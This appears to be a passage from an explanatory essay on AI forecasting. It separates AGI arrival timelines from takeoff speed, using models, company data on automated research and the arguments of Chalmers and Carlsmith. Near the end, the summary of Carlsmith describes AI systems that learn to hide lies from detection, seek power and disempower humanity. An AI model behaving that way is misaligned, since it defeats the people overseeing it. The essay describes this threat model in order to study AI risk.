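AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, released a model in December 2025 that covers both periods in the same simulation. In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a leading developer's coding. In the second, it acquires what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI can do all the software research without people. In the third, AI improves itself in an intelligence explosion, although in some runs this stalls until developers have more computing power.

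The speed of the last stage depends heavily on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the one before. Let b be the ratio between one doubling time and the previous one if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take:

b = 0.7: 6 + 4.2 + 2.9 + 2.1 + 1.4 ≈ 17 months  
b = 1.2: 6 + 7.2 + 8.6 + 10.4 + 12.4 ≈ 45 months

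The model's median for b is 1.2. A value of 0.7 corresponds to the median assumptions behind *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, in which takeoff is very fast. Takeoffs in the model are faster than you would expect from b alone, because developers also get more computing power and better automated coding.

In 17% of all runs, b is at least as low as in *AI 2027*. The share is 35% among runs in which AI surpasses a leading developer's human coders in 2027. These runs are therefore about twice as likely as runs overall to have such an aggressive takeoff, but most don't. A forecaster who was certain of a 2027 arrival would still have to argue separately for a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*.

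Part of the association comes from how the model works. If automation greatly speeds up research, it does so both before and after AI surpasses human coders. But AI Futures Project also chose to correlate its assumptions about how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. That seems reasonable, since the same advances in training might improve both skills. However, the 35% therefore partly reflects what the forecasters already believed, so it isn't independent evidence that early arrival and fast takeoff go together.

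Kokotajlo has doubts about the association between short timelines and fast takeoff in his group's model. Part of him expects an extremely fast takeoff if AGI arrives late, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then. He also trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines. He thinks that disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than new data on its inputs.

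In August 2026, AI Futures Project updated the model to include the time needed to train a new system before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely but had little effect on the group's timelines. The group's expected arrival dates became slightly earlier after it added other ways of estimating them, such as how much AI speeds up programmers' work, so its views on takeoff and timelines moved in opposite directions.

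The same update shows how changing a forecast of when AI will arrive can also change the forecast of takeoff speed. The model gave a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030, but one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. To do this, he gave the model's early runs less weight and its late runs more. If the early runs have faster takeoffs, this reweighting also makes his expected takeoff slower, even though his reason for lowering the figure had nothing to do with takeoff.

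### Fast and slow feedback loops

Forethought expects slower takeoff on longer timelines, partly because if each improvement in AI takes more time and money, AGI arrives later and further progress is slower as well. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* develops a more specific reason. AI could accelerate its own development by improving software, designing better chips, and producing more chips. These three feedback loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the fastest ones first.

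Software is the fastest way to improve AI's research ability because developers can write and test a new algorithm on the chips they already own. A better chip design has to be manufactured before anyone can use it, and producing many more chips requires new factories, equipment and energy. Suppose AI's research ability doubled every three months through software, every year through chip design and every two years through chip production. Five doublings would then take fifteen months, five years and ten years respectively.

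An intelligence explosion in 2027 would have to rely mainly on software, since AI would not have had time to transform chip manufacturing. If the explosion came in 2045 instead, that might be because software improvements alone had not been enough to start it earlier. In that case, it would also depend on slower feedback loops, such as AI improving chip manufacturing, and takeoff would take longer. Date and speed could therefore be correlated even if the date had no direct effect on speed.

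The slower loops can also shorten a takeoff. AI Futures Project leaves automated chip research and production out of its model, so two of its forecasters expect shorter takeoffs than the model predicts. Halstead thinks including this automation would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. An explosion that needs new factories may be slower than one based on software, but still faster than if people had to design and build everything themselves. So if AI eventually automates all three loops, a late takeoff may not be as slow as Forethought's argument suggests.

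Cotra also expects slower takeoff to come with a longer timeline. Her fast and slow scenarios both start from 2028, but she notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that the slower one would probably start later in reality. A slower takeoff would also leave more room for progress to speed up before full automation.

Forecasters don't always pair short timelines with fast takeoff. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect AGI within a few years but little or no takeoff afterwards. A forecaster's timeline can therefore be a poor guide to their view of takeoff, even if early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated in models such as the AI Futures Project's.

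### What the correlation does to estimates of risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow, regardless of when AGI arrives. Suppose also that the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% if AGI arrives early and 20% if it arrives late. These numbers are invented. The conditional risk, meaning the risk given each arrival date, is then:

early arrival: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%  
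late arrival: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

The risk is 12 percentage points higher if AI arrives early, but only because early arrival is evidence about how fast takeoff will be. Someone who already knew that takeoff would be fast would put the risk at 40% whichever of the two dates AI arrived.

Now suppose that an early arrival also adds five points of risk whatever the takeoff speed, because people have had less time to prepare. The risk is then 33% for early arrival and 16% for late arrival. Five points of the 17-point gap come from having less time to prepare, and the other twelve come from the greater chance of a fast takeoff.

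Most of the late arrivals in this forecast have slow takeoffs because AGI turned out to be hard to build. A law that stops developers for ten years doesn't make AGI any harder to build, so if AGI would have been easy to build and takeoff would have been fast, both can still be true when the law expires. Delaying AGI from the early date to the late one would then remove the five points of risk that come from lack of preparation but not the other twelve, so the risk would fall from 33% to 28% rather than to 16%.

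| What happens | Chance of fast takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, so AGI arrives early | 60% | 33% |
| A delay leaves takeoff speed unchanged | 60% | 28% |
| A delay makes fast takeoff somewhat less likely | 40% | 22% |
| A delay makes fast takeoff as unlikely as when AGI is hard to build | 20% | 16% |
| A delay makes fast takeoff more likely | 80% | 34% |

In the last row, the delay slightly increases the overall risk even though people are better prepared. This could happen if developers accumulated unused computing power while they waited. A delay is more likely to reduce the other twelve points if it includes measures that continue during takeoff, such as a limit on the computing power developers can use to train new systems.

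Comparing a forecasting model's runs where AGI arrives early with those where it arrives late can mislead people about how a deliberate delay would affect takeoff. AI Futures Project now assumes that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so its late runs are late for reasons such as slower growth in computing power or harder research, not government restrictions. To learn what a deliberate delay would do, a forecaster has to add the delay to each run, keep the difficulty of AGI the same, and see whether takeoff changes. The group says its August update makes it possible to simulate policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

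The invented gap of twelve points may also be larger than current models support. If the 40% risk applied to runs at least as aggressive as *AI 2027* and the 10% risk to all others, the group's December 2025 results would give:

runs with early arrival: 0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 10% = 20.5%  
all runs: 0.17 × 40% + 0.83 × 10% = 15.1%

The difference is about five points. Davidson's 2023 probabilities for a takeoff under one year differ by a similar amount, at 22% if AGI needs 10³¹ FLOP and 17.5% if it needs 10³⁶. The first comparison sets early runs against all runs and the second compares two levels of difficulty, so neither directly compares early and late arrival. Still, they suggest that the correlation could be real and account for only a modest part of the difference in risk.

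Preparation may also matter more if takeoff is fast, because people have little time to do anything they didn't do beforehand. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% if AGI arrives early and 20% if it arrives late. Suppose also that early arrival raises the risk under fast takeoff from 40% to 48% but leaves the risk under slow takeoff at 10%. The overall risk is then 32.8% with early arrival and 16% with late arrival. How much of that 16.8-point difference comes from the date itself depends on the chance of a fast takeoff. Changing the arrival from early to late lowers the risk by 4.8 points if that chance is held at 60%, but by only 1.6 points if it is held at 20%. A claim that short timelines cause a certain share of the risk therefore has to specify what happens to takeoff.

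### What surveys of experts can show

Surveys could provide the probabilities that these calculations need, but a survey that asks only for dates can't separate the effects of date and speed. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for unaided machines to outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for AI to be able to fully automate all human occupations. The two milestones sound similar, but the medians were 69 years apart. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the chance of a milestone by a certain year or the year when it would reach a certain chance.

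These results are weak evidence about arrival dates, and the two medians contain no information about takeoff speed or risk. Even if a survey asked about all three, separate medians wouldn't show how the three are related. Suppose the median answers were an even chance of AGI by 2045, a 30% chance of fast takeoff and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those figures could arise whether early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, with slow takeoff or with neither.

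To do the calculation above, each expert would have to estimate seven probabilities: the chance of early arrival, the chance of fast takeoff given early arrival and given late arrival, and the chance of catastrophe given each of the four combinations of date and speed. Researchers could then work out how much of an expert's risk estimate came from the date and how much from takeoff speed.

It would be less informative to check whether the experts who expect AGI soonest also expect the most risk. Some people may give earlier dates, faster takeoffs and higher risks because they are more impressed by AI in general. Others may use a weak definition of AGI, which would give them early dates and slow takeoffs. Either difference could produce a correlation between people's answers, even if none of them thinks an earlier arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely.

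## Does fast progress today show that takeoff will be fast?

Fast AI progress today supports the claim that AGI is near much more directly than the claim that takeoff will be fast. The current rate of progress is separate from both the date AGI arrives and the length of takeoff.

Suppose an index of AI capability is rising by 15 points a year and AGI is 60 points away. AGI arrives in four years if that rate continues, and in two if it doubles tomorrow. Suppose also that superintelligence is another 60 points beyond AGI. The length of takeoff then depends on the rate after AGI arrives:

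at 120 points a year: 60 ÷ 120 = 6 months  
at 15 points a year: 60 ÷ 15 = 4 years  
at 6 points a year: 60 ÷ 6 = 10 years

Today's progress could lead to any of the three takeoffs. Progress could speed up because AI does the research, or slow down because improvements get harder to find or companies can't afford to keep buying more chips. If it slows down, rapid progress now could still lead to an early AGI and then a slow takeoff.

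*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI research in which people can misread the present rate of progress in two ways. Progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and it can start to feed on itself before anyone sees it speed up.

### When better AI speeds up AI research

As in the AI Futures Model, takeoff is faster if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Whether that happens depends on two opposing effects: better AI makes researchers more productive, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that each time AI algorithms become twice as efficient, the next doubling takes h times as much research, while the better AI multiplies monthly research output by q. Then:

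time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × h ÷ q

Progress speeds up only if q is greater than h. Suppose h is 3 and the first doubling takes twelve months. If better AI quadruples research output after each doubling, the next two doublings take nine and about seven months. If it only doubles research output, they take eighteen and twenty-seven months. Research output grows a lot in both cases, but it outpaces the rising difficulty only in the first.

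The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that this doesn't follow, because even fully automated research can run into diminishing returns. They ask instead what would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if companies add no more staff or chips. Their condition has three terms:

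return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. It is lower if good ideas are harder to find. The second term is how much extra research effort a company gets from more capable AI, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

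If the product is exactly 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 1% improvement. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and below 1, the effect dies away. *Recursive Criticality* has a similar threshold for what it calls a reproduction number. Epidemiologists use that term for the average number of people each patient infects, and an epidemic grows if the number is above 1.

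### Evidence about the arrival date

METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress, is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a horizon of about six hours for the best model of 2025 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. He reports that Cotra thought it not unreasonable to expect about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Going from twelve hours to 100 would take about three doublings in eleven months, or one every three and a half months.

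METR's existing tasks are too short to test this forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. That result would fit a true horizon of either 20 or 100 hours, so it doesn't show whether progress has sped up.

Longer tasks would solve that problem, but they still wouldn't show why the horizon was growing. It could double because AI was doing more of the research, or because a company had trained its latest model with far more computing power. Either would be evidence of an earlier arrival, but only AI's larger share of the research would be evidence of feedback.

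The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has the same limitation. In April, Anthropic estimated how much the index's growth had recently sped up. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the turning point was the release of Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it was the release of Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview. The second estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

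Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Mythos Preview could mark the start of an acceleration but says it is too early to tell. The model is a single data point, and Anthropic may have trained it with an unusually large increase in computing power that it can't keep repeating. Epoch AI, using data up to 1 September, estimates that the index has grown by an average of about 14 points a year since September 2024. A two-year average could hide a change in the last few months, but it gives little support to the idea that the index is now in a sustained period of much faster growth.

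### Evidence about automated research

To estimate takeoff speed, forecasters need to know how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated. Most of the available figures therefore come from companies reporting on themselves.

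Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks from 0 (no AI use) to 5 (AI works without people). At level 4, Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at that level or higher. No area Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

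The index measures the share of work that AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check its work and wait for experiments to finish. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, but that it didn't yet believe research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

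OpenAI said it used 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for each human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output, but effort can fail to produce anything useful. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that agents rarely did high-level planning, and that tasks which are difficult to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

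By November, OpenAI had stronger evidence of automation. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In a separate breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. If launching a run takes up much of a researcher's day, near-perfect monitoring won't save much time.

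OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A researcher who gives that answer values six people with agents as much as ten without, so they think one person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. The survey doesn't measure what the smaller teams would achieve.

Self-reported productivity gains from AI vary widely. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, while a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the benefit at Anthropic was equivalent to everyone working about 1.55 times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, cites research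 showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR has run an independent test using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches, but people still have to pick the apples it can't reach. A company that had just started using such agents could therefore progress quickly at first but soon slow down.

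### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their condition. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research effort, including staff and experiments, also roughly triples, so the return to research is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch index, on which tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. In the units they use, this makes the third term 6.5. If e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, the condition is:

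1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15

Each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain per point is:

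4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9%

At 9%, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. A 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to further improvements of about 5.6%, 3.2%, 1.8%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. With these numbers, AI could more than double the rate of progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

The estimate of 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and if the true gain were 1.55-fold, the estimate would fall to less than 3% per point. Research also requires computing power for experiments, so doubling what each researcher can do doesn't double total research effort.

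But an average over 16 points would not show whether the gain per point had changed recently. For example, if productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because early chatbots were of little use to researchers and later models have been much more helpful.

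The threshold is uncertain too. The published estimates they cite for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency include 2.5-fold for the first stage of training in the largest models, and 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process. If research effort still triples each year and the third term stays at 6.5, the threshold changes as follows:

| Algorithmic efficiency grows each year by a factor of | Gain in research needed per index point |
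|---|---|
| 2.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 3.5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, a 9% gain per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input, so the calculation can't rule out strong feedback. It does show that feedback can be too weak to sustain itself even when the figures for automated research are impressive.

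Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there for long. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total cost falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency less than doubles, and further progress on the same process can save at most another 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They think AI is more likely to speed up work that a computer can easily check, such as optimising code, than work such as designing new model architectures.

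AI might also improve much more at AI research than at other things. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while AI's abilities in business, politics or laboratory science rose more gradually, and takeoff to superintelligence would be slower than progress in AI research suggested. But the AI systems doing this research might discover methods that let AI learn other skills quickly, and the wider takeoff could speed up later.

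### Has the loop already started?

Some people who run AI development believe that the feedback is already having a large effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes slowing development, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He says that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry, and cites an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as one example. Pachocki writes there that "getting there" isn't the main challenge in automating AI research; he thinks keeping people involved is harder, as Kahn reports.

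Both men can see models and internal data that outsiders can't. Some public evidence also supports their view. Anthropic compared the decisions of human researchers and Claude on real research problems, and Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Many people expected that choosing what to do next in research would remain difficult for AI, so progress there could remove an important bottleneck.

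Cunningham and colleagues agree that AI is contributing to its own development, but their calculation suggests that this feedback loop is still too weak to keep accelerating by itself. They see several reasons why it might stay weak. Autonomous agents could soon run out of easy improvements, and better algorithms may need more computing power before they make much difference. Developers have increased the computing power they use for training by four to five times a year since 2010, and they may not be able to raise enough money to keep up that pace. Local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, could make this even harder.

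Part of this disagreement is about terminology. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind the paper note that some people call any feedback from AI to AI research "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for fully autonomous improvement or for growth that keeps accelerating. AI could have greatly sped up progress since the summer, as Amodei believes, without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The two economists describe their calibration as "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

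Takeoff speed also depends on what developers choose to do. Pachocki expects progress will increasingly have to wait until developers are confident that they can monitor their systems. If they do wait, takeoff could be slow even with strong technical feedback. Forecasts made before most of the 2026 evidence leaned against a large acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked how likely effective compute was to be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Cunningham and colleagues present these forecasts alongside Jack Clark's May 2026 forecast of a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. An AI could do that without each generation arriving faster than the last, so Clark's forecast is more about when such AI will arrive than about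 how fast takeoff will be.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that almost all the useful evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to run randomised trials of how much more research people do with a more capable model. For example, a company could give half its teams a new model and leave the others with the previous one. If the new model were one point higher on the Epoch index and the teams using it got 3% more research done, the feedback would be far below the 15% threshold. If they got 20% more done, and the next few models produced similar gains, that would be much stronger evidence for a fast takeoff than another rise in the index.

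## Where do arguments about AI risk confuse the two?

The best-known arguments about AI risk mostly keep the arrival date and takeoff speed separate. People tend to confuse the two when they retell an argument in a sentence or two and leave out the premise about takeoff, so that the conclusion rests on the date alone. This happens in four main ways. In each case, restoring the missing premise makes the argument valid again, although the premise may be false.

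### Inferring "no time to iterate" from an early date

People who expect AGI soon sometimes argue like this:

1. AGI will arrive by 2029.
2. Developers can align superintelligence only by testing AGI-level systems and correcting their faults many times.
3. So developers won't have time to align superintelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because AGI-level systems exist only after AGI arrives, and the argument puts no limit on how long developers will have them before superintelligence. It also needs the premise that takeoff will be too short for many rounds of correction. If each round takes four months, AGI in 2029 followed by a ten-year takeoff allows thirty rounds, while AGI in 2045 followed by a two-year takeoff allows six.

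An early AGI date is enough by itself if developers have to finish alignment work before AGI exists. The second step would then have to include that premise, for example by claiming that alignment needs fifteen years of theoretical research. That is a different claim about what alignment requires, and it needs its own evidence.

### Changing the definition of AGI midway

A second argument uses one word for two machines:

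1. AGI will arrive by 2027.
2. AGI can do the work of the best AI researchers, so it will produce superintelligence within a year.
3. So superintelligence will arrive by 2028.

This argument is valid if "AGI" means the same thing throughout. But the evidence for the first step is often about weaker systems, such as an assistant that does most office work under supervision. The argument then needs the further premise that such an assistant can already do the best researchers' work or will be able to very soon.

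In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the intelligence explosion, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Average humans don't design better AI systems, so he has to argue for a separate premise that AI will soon lead to AI+.

Writers can also use "takeoff" to mean an event instead of a speed. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists "fast takeoff" among the terms "given to the surpassing of human intelligence by machine intelligence". A reader who took this literally would count every forecast of superhuman AI as a forecast of fast takeoff, even if machines got there after fifty years of slow progress. The article later describes a phase of self-improvement and very rapid growth, so the problem is more in its list of terms than in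 the events it describes.

Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) avoid confusing the two. They note that many of the largest AI organisations aim to build human-level AGI within the next decade, and they investigate the transition from AGI to superintelligence as a separate question.

### Treating a correlation as an effect of the date

The third mistake concerns what a delay would achieve:

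1. The risk of catastrophe is higher in worlds where AGI arrives early than in worlds where it arrives late.
2. So delaying AGI from the early date to the late one would remove the difference.

The missing premise is that the delay would also change everything else that differs between those worlds. Forethought, for example, expects both a better-prepared safety community and a slower takeoff if AGI arrives in 2045. A deliberate delay could give people time to prepare but wouldn't necessarily slow takeoff, so it might remove only a small part of the difference.

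The same mistake can lead someone to argue that companies should build AGI faster because short timelines could come with a soft takeoff. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a simple model in which short timelines can come with softer takeoffs, but shortening timelines by investing more will probably make takeoff faster.

### Hearing "slow takeoff" as "long timelines"

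The fourth confusion comes from ordinary English:

1. Takeoff will be slow.
2. So AGI is a long way off.
3. So there is no hurry.

The second step follows from the first only if the slow takeoff hasn't started and won't start soon. If it started last year, AGI could be close.

The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes how its author long took "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, and equated this with long timelines. The author thinks the confusion arose because Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both that AI would arrive later and that takeoff would be smoother. The post predicts that policymakers will make the same mistake and therefore adopt misleading strategies, and its author offers to bet money on this.

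Even this post partly mixes the two. A takeoff that takes more calendar time is a long takeoff, which is not the same as a long timeline. Similarly, reaching advanced AI at an earlier date doesn't make a takeoff faster, yet the title calls a smooth takeoff "even faster" because it may get there earlier. One commenter similarly objects that "fast" suggests the slope of the curve to them.

The post lists "soft" and "hard" as acceptable alternatives to "smooth" and "sharp". It also lists "continuous" and "discontinuous", but predicts that people will give up on words with so many syllables. All three pairs describe, or at least suggest, the shape of the curve, which leaves no word for how long takeoff lasts. The commenter suggests calling takeoff rapid or gradual and its onset soon or late. This is clumsier, but it is the only one of these proposals with a separate word for when takeoff begins.

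The words "sooner" and "later" also cause confusion. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* presents slow takeoff as the view on which AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous, because "slow-takeoff views usually imply that AI has a large impact later", counting from the present (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Both can be right, because they use different reference points. Suppose one forecaster expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly in 2030, with no large effects before then. Another expects large effects from 2038 and superintelligence in 2045. In the second forecast, large effects begin seven years before superintelligence instead of at the same time, but eight years later than in the first forecast. Someone who hears only that slow takeoff means "sooner" can't tell whether the speaker means sooner relative to superintelligence or sooner relative to today.

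### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

Published arguments are easier to check for these mistakes when the author numbers the premises, as Chalmers does. His word for superintelligence is "AI++". In slightly shortened form, the argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

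Each line is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. Chalmers cautiously defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He thought "within years" was also a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040. He therefore combined a fairly long timeline with a possibly fast takeoff, and a reader can change either figure without changing the other.

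He defends the two claims with different arguments. He argues that AI will arrive because people will eventually be able to simulate a human brain, and because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it much faster. His argument about what happens after that relies on Good's idea that each generation of machines can design a more intelligent one.

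Chalmers points out that this second argument, as he first sets it out, shows only that superintelligence will come, without the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. The addition matters a great deal. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, however measured. Then:

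1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107, so superintelligence takes 49 generations  
at one month per generation: about 4 years  
at five years per generation: 245 years

Both are intelligence explosions in Good's sense, since machines keep designing better machines, but only one is a fast takeoff by any common definition.

He defends speed less thoroughly than he defends the possibility of superintelligence. He gives the hardware premise one sentence. For the step from AI to AI+, he argues that developers will probably build AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve. His case that AI+ comes soon therefore depends largely on the word "easily". A developer might know exactly how to extend a method and still need ten years and a new generation of chips to do it.

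Chalmers also describes a way his argument could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence produced only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, although he expects the gains to grow. An opponent who raised this objection would be disputing takeoff and could still accept any arrival date for AI. Chalmers's argument also addresses only whether superintelligence will exist. He treats whether it will be good or bad separately, so anyone who uses his argument to predict a catastrophe has to add premises about the machines' goals.

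### Carlsmith's argument without a takeoff premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, supplies those premises. His argument has six steps, and each assumes the ones before. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at some powerful kinds of work, makes plans, and understands what it would mean to gain power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy it.
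3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

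Carlsmith's argument opens with a date, but he writes that its main reasoning doesn't require AI to arrive in any particular period. He chose 2070 to remind himself and his readers that many of them should expect to live to see whether he is right. He grants that the date can matter, for example because we can learn less from present-day systems about AI that is many decades away. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates his time limit as the precondition that the relevant systems will arrive "in the not-too-distant future".

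The time limit mainly affects the final estimate. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Suppose someone gave the first step a 50% chance in 2021 and is now certain of it. If they keep the other five probabilities the same, their overall estimate doubles, even though they have learned nothing about takeoff or how hard alignment is.

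Carlsmith is also explicit about takeoff. He separates five things that people often combine:

- rapid progress from one level of capability to a much higher one
- progress much faster than past trends would suggest
- progress that leaves one group or one AI far ahead of everyone else
- feedback from AI to AI research that leads to explosive growth
- a single system that repeatedly improves itself

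A takeoff can have the first feature without any of the others. Carlsmith reports that some people think misaligned AI is an existential risk only if some combination of the five features occurs. He disagrees, and assumes none of them.

Carlsmith's argument does need something in their place, because a slow takeoff gives people time to notice misbehaviour and correct it. He gives three reasons why people might still fail to do so. Punishing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems can better predict which attempts to gain power would fail, so visible misbehaviour may become rarer even if alignment hasn't improved. And some developers may deploy systems that they know are flawed because they want money or power, or because they think the risk is small.

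He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about the problem in the 1980s, yet countries still haven't solved it. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, but people had decades of warning about a slow-moving problem and it still got worse.

Carlsmith thinks people's position would be precarious if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth. That could happen gradually and with no single system in charge, so his argument doesn't require one AI to pull ahead, either.

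Takeoff speed still matters to his argument. He worries that rapid progress would leave little time between the first serious warnings and highly capable AI, and that interval could be short whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2065. Takeoff speed mostly affects his fifth step, since a faster takeoff makes it harder to stop an AI that has begun to seek power. A single probability for that step averages over fast and slow takeoffs, so two readers could both say 40% while expecting very different takeoff speeds.

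### Situational Awareness and AI 2027

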